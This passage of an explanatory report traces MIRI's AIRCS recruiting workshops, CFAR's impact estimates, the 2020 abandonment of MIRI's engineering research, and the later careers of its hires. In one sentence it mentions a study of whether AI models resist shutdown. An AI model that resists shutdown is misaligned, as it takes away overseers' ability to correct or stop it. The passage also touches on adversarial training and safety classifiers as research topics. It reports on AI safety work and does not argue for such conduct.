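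CFAR also published figures for all its programmes, not just AIRCS, including general workshops on reasoning and the summer fellows programme. It counted 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and the alignment teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 had attended "a workshop of some sort", and CFAR thought that workshops had played a non-trivial causal role in at least 15 of their careers. Some of the twelve AIRCS graduates are presumably among the 38, so the figures can't be added together.

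CFAR told donors that its work had disproportionately benefited MIRI, and that anyone who thought MIRI's research had little value should lower their estimate of CFAR's impact. This applies even more to AIRCS, since at least half of its known placements were at MIRI.

Outside opinion adds little to the evidence on hiring. Ben Pace of LessWrong, who was close to both organisations, thought the long process was healthy because it let the two sides understand each other better than a two-hour interview or a coding project would. The largest outside funder on record was Open Philanthropy, a foundation that made grants to both. In February 2019, it recommended $2,652,500 over two years for MIRI and listed "computer scientist workshops" among the planned activities (Open Philanthropy, 2019). The money was for general support, so the grant shows that the foundation knew of the workshops and was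 willing to help pay for them, but not how well it thought they worked.

A year later it recommended a $375,000 "exit grant" to CFAR, enough for about one more year of operation, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality* (2020). It was interested in CFAR's workshops mainly because they might lead people of outstanding potential to pursue careers with more impact, often through closer ties to effective altruism. It also noted that CFAR was particularly interested in supplying people for work on AI risk. The announcement did not mention AIRCS or explain why the support was ending.

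## What became of the research, the workshops and the hires after 2019

In its December 2019 fundraising post, MIRI expected to keep recruiting at much the same pace. It planned ten AIRCS workshops for 2020, up from eight, and expected to add about ten research staff by the end of 2021. It budgeted $6.4 million to $7.4 million for 2020 and wanted more than a year's spending in reserve so that it could keep paying the salaries it offered. It called the workshops the best way it knew to set talented people on a path to contributing to AI research.

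In the same post, Soares gave a more mixed report on the research. Progress had been slower than he expected, and he was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusions. But he felt less confused each week. For example, he had noticed that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and comparison, was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. He expected exciting results "reasonably soon", and MIRI remained optimistic that more staff hours would bring faster progress.

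### The end of the workshops

MIRI held its last AIRCS workshops in late 2019 and early 2020. In March 2020, because of the pandemic, it moved most of its operations from Berkeley to more rural areas and relied more on remote work. It could hardly have continued residential workshops in their usual form.

MIRI never resumed the workshops. It later added to the series' web page that as of 2023 it was not actively planning more, though it might hold some in future. The pandemic doesn't explain why, because other organisations had long since gone back to holding residential events by then. A more likely reason is that MIRI's leaders had lost confidence in the research they had been recruiting for, though MIRI doesn't seem to have said so. Its strategy update of December 2020 mentioned neither AIRCS nor the goal of ten more research staff.

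### Soares's verdict on the research

In that update, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed" (MIRI, 2020). He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as the focus of their work. He had reported steady progress only a year earlier.

Soares was unsure whether MIRI had done the work badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Slow progress was part of the reason for losing hope. He thought alignment researchers had to succeed before AGI arrived, and that a project too slow to do so was worth dropping for one with a real chance. He and others at MIRI still had some hope in the theory. They had no obvious replacement, since MIRI's research leaders were also pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen from other groups.

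Lack of money wasn't the cause, since MIRI had received more than $6 million that year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy. It chose not to hold a formal fundraiser while its plans were unsettled. It spent slightly more than $7.4 million, above its main estimate, largely because it relocated staff and took precautions against the virus.

The pandemic may have sped up the decision. Many of the researchers had spent the year living and working together in small quarantine groups in the countryside. MIRI reported that this had led to quicker feedback, more experiments on the most important questions, and more changes of direction, the biggest of which was the move away from the 2017 research.

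Some of the programme's staff were leaving, as MIRI moved away from lines of work "they were particularly suited for". Others were trying to rescue the research, and a third group had turned to different experiments. MIRI gave no names or numbers for any group.

The departures matter for judging the pipeline because MIRI had selected people for the skills this programme needed, such as a command of difficult Haskell. Selecting people this carefully made sense if the programme was going to last. When it didn't, those specialised skills became less useful to MIRI, though general programming skill and an interest in AI risk could still be useful elsewhere.

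Soares's three explanations also imply different things about the hiring drive. If MIRI had carried out the work badly, better management or a different mix of people might have saved it. If the problem was too difficult, more engineers would have helped, but perhaps not enough. If the theory was wrong, hiring faster would mainly have made the mistake more expensive. Because so little of the research is public, outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. They do know that MIRI's leaders still found progress too slow after the research team had grown.

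MIRI's mathematical research continued, and MIRI considered two theoretical frameworks its most interesting public work from 2020. In Cartesian frames, Scott Garrabrant treated the boundary between an agent and its environment as something that depends on how one divides up a situation. In infra-Bayesianism, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel modelled reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the true state of the world. MIRI also continued to support the 2017 programme on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022.

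### The recruiter's next programme

Shlegeris left for Redwood Research, a Berkeley nonprofit that works on AI safety through experiments on existing kinds of AI model. He has worked there since mid-2021 and is now chief executive, according to its page *Buck Shlegeris*. When Redwood Research introduced itself on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2021, it had ten staff and he was chief technology officer.

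In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast* (2026), Shlegeris and his colleague Ryan Greenblatt recounted that MIRI had by then "kind of given up on" the big project Shlegeris had been working on. Redwood's first project used standard machine learning, to which MIRI had sought an alternative. The staff trained a classifier to stop a language model from continuing a story in a way that described an injury. Shlegeris thought the project went surprisingly badly and had little influence, and he wished they had started with something that took a month.

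In December 2021, less than two years after the last AIRCS workshop, he helped start another residential programme, the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB). About 40 people came to Berkeley to study machine learning intensively for three weeks. He wanted participants to do good safety research at Redwood, do it at other organisations, or do other work he considered valuable, and he gave these three aims about equal weight. The first two are close to what MIRI and CFAR had wanted from AIRCS.

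Unlike AIRCS, MLAB mainly taught a technical skill. Shlegeris said about 70% of the motivation for MLAB was to help people who were already quite interested in AI safety get jobs in it and do them better. At AIRCS he had sometimes taken a chance on clever programmers with little background in the subject, such as Arthur Milchior. He traced the idea for MLAB to a coding bootcamp he had attended at 19, where people hoping to change careers lived and programmed together.

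Shlegeris considered MLAB fairly successful. He said that many of its participants, perhaps most, now work on AI safety, but that the programme obviously hadn't made the difference for a lot of them. CFAR had also found it hard to estimate the effect of AIRCS, and choosing people who are already interested probably makes this harder. One participant's case suggests that such effects can take years. A young trader said he was very unlikely to switch to safety work because he would have to give up his high salary, but Shlegeris later found him doing it at an AI company.

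Shlegeris also reflected on honesty towards recruits, an issue in Milchior's complaint about AIRCS. In its early days, Redwood was competing with Anthropic for staff, and he felt pressure to make Redwood look strong and competent. Redwood first presented its classifier results too favourably, then published an apology and a more careful account. He now thinks Redwood should have relied on high standards of accuracy to attract people who cared about them.

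He also worried that he might mislead candidates by telling them that the work reduces the risk of an AI takeover without explaining his more unusual reasons for doing it, which involve other universes and the possibility that we live in a simulation. Greenblatt was less troubled, and compared the omission to a chair company not telling new employees that chairs are mostly empty space.

### Where the engineers went

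At least two of MIRI's announced engineering and research hires also worked at Redwood. One was Ben Weinstein-Raun, the only named hire MIRI publicly linked to a particular workshop. He is now a senior researcher at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, and acting director of AI Impacts, which studies how AI may develop. Palisade says he previously worked at SecureDNA, which works on screening orders for synthetic DNA.

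The other was Seraphina Nix, who came to MIRI from university. She worked on type theory at MIRI and then on adversarial training at Redwood, which involves training a model on inputs designed to make it fail. She later designed benchmarks for advanced AI models at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them, and has since left, according to METR's page *Seraphina Nix*. Her move from type theory to machine learning shows that someone MIRI hired for its unusual programme could adapt to more conventional safety work.

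Jeremy Schlatter, a former Google and OpenAI engineer who joined MIRI in 2019, later led a study of whether AI models resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses that study.

James Payor has stayed closest to the technical interests of the old programme. He is developing a programming language with dependent types, which let a programmer state properties such as "this function returns its input list in sorted order" and have the computer check them. MIRI had listed experience with such types as useful for its own work. Payor says he has spent most of 2025 and 2026 on this kind of research, and hopes to make it feel natural to rewrite all software with computer-checked guarantees. He also thinks companies trying to build AGI should stop, and that nearly all work at the frontier, including work done in the name of safety, is making things worse.

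Edward Kmett is the clearest example of a hire whose usefulness depended on the programme. In August 2021, he explained in a public Haskell chat channel (*Logs*, 2021) that he had begun working with Groq, a maker of AI chips, to get computing power for MIRI. When MIRI decided to change the direction of its research, he stepped down and joined Groq full time. He felt he had multiplied the output of MIRI's researchers "when there was a lot more Haskell going on". He still believed in MIRI's mission, but doubted that paying him to live in Berkeley and funding his computing was the best use of its money at the time. He also offered to fly out and help with workshops without pay.

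Kmett became Groq's head of software, and by 2025 he was on the leadership team of Positron, which builds hardware for running large language models. MIRI had hired him partly to bring other functional programmers into alignment research, but he went to work in the industry that supplies computing power for AI. While at Groq, he said he wanted to make such hardware more useful for programs that people can reason about, which is close to his aim at MIRI.

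It is unclear what Rafe Kennedy, who joined in 2019 after working as an independent researcher on existential risk, did after MIRI.

At least three of these six hires therefore went on to safety work at other organisations. This is a good record for people who had to find new work after a research programme failed, but it is weak evidence about AIRCS. Payor and Kmett appear to have reached MIRI by other routes, and MIRI never said whether Schlatter, Nix or Kennedy had attended a workshop before it hired them. Weinstein-Raun's and Nix's professional biographies list their employers but not what led them into the field. The attendees who went straight from AIRCS to other safety groups are even harder to trace, because CFAR counted them without naming them.

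### From research to policy

After two years of looking for a new plan, MIRI changed its priorities in 2023. Malo Bourgon, who became chief executive that year, explained in January 2024 that policy and communications would probably now come before research. MIRI made the change because it had less hope than before that anyone would solve alignment in time, and because the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than it had expected. Its main policy aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans. Bourgon called 2017 to 2020 MIRI's "engineering-heavy" period.

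One reader of the post wondered whether staff whom MIRI had probably recruited for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment could adapt to policy and outreach. Someone at MIRI dissented in the post. They thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and wanted it to hire more empirical researchers.

Duleba (2026) wrote in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that MIRI had never stopped its alignment research, but that this was now a much smaller part of what it did. She had managed MIRI's communications team for about a year and a half, and left early in 2026 to work independently on technical alignment.

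MIRI still hires technical people, though it doesn't seem to have run anything like AIRCS for engineers since 2020. Bourgon told people who wanted to work there to watch its careers page. MIRI's former recruiter had helped to build Redwood, and Bourgon wrote that MIRI often directed researchers and engineers there if they didn't obviously fit its own "far more unusual and constrained" research. He added that MIRI had helped set up a shared office for Redwood and similar groups.

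MIRI can also now hire from training programmes that other groups run. Peter Barnett, who joined in December 2022 to work on technical alignment, had already been in the first cohort of MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, and had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. He has since moved to MIRI's Technical Governance Team, according to MIRI's staff page *Peter Barnett*. For candidates like him, other organisations have already done much of the work that MIRI once needed its own workshops to do.
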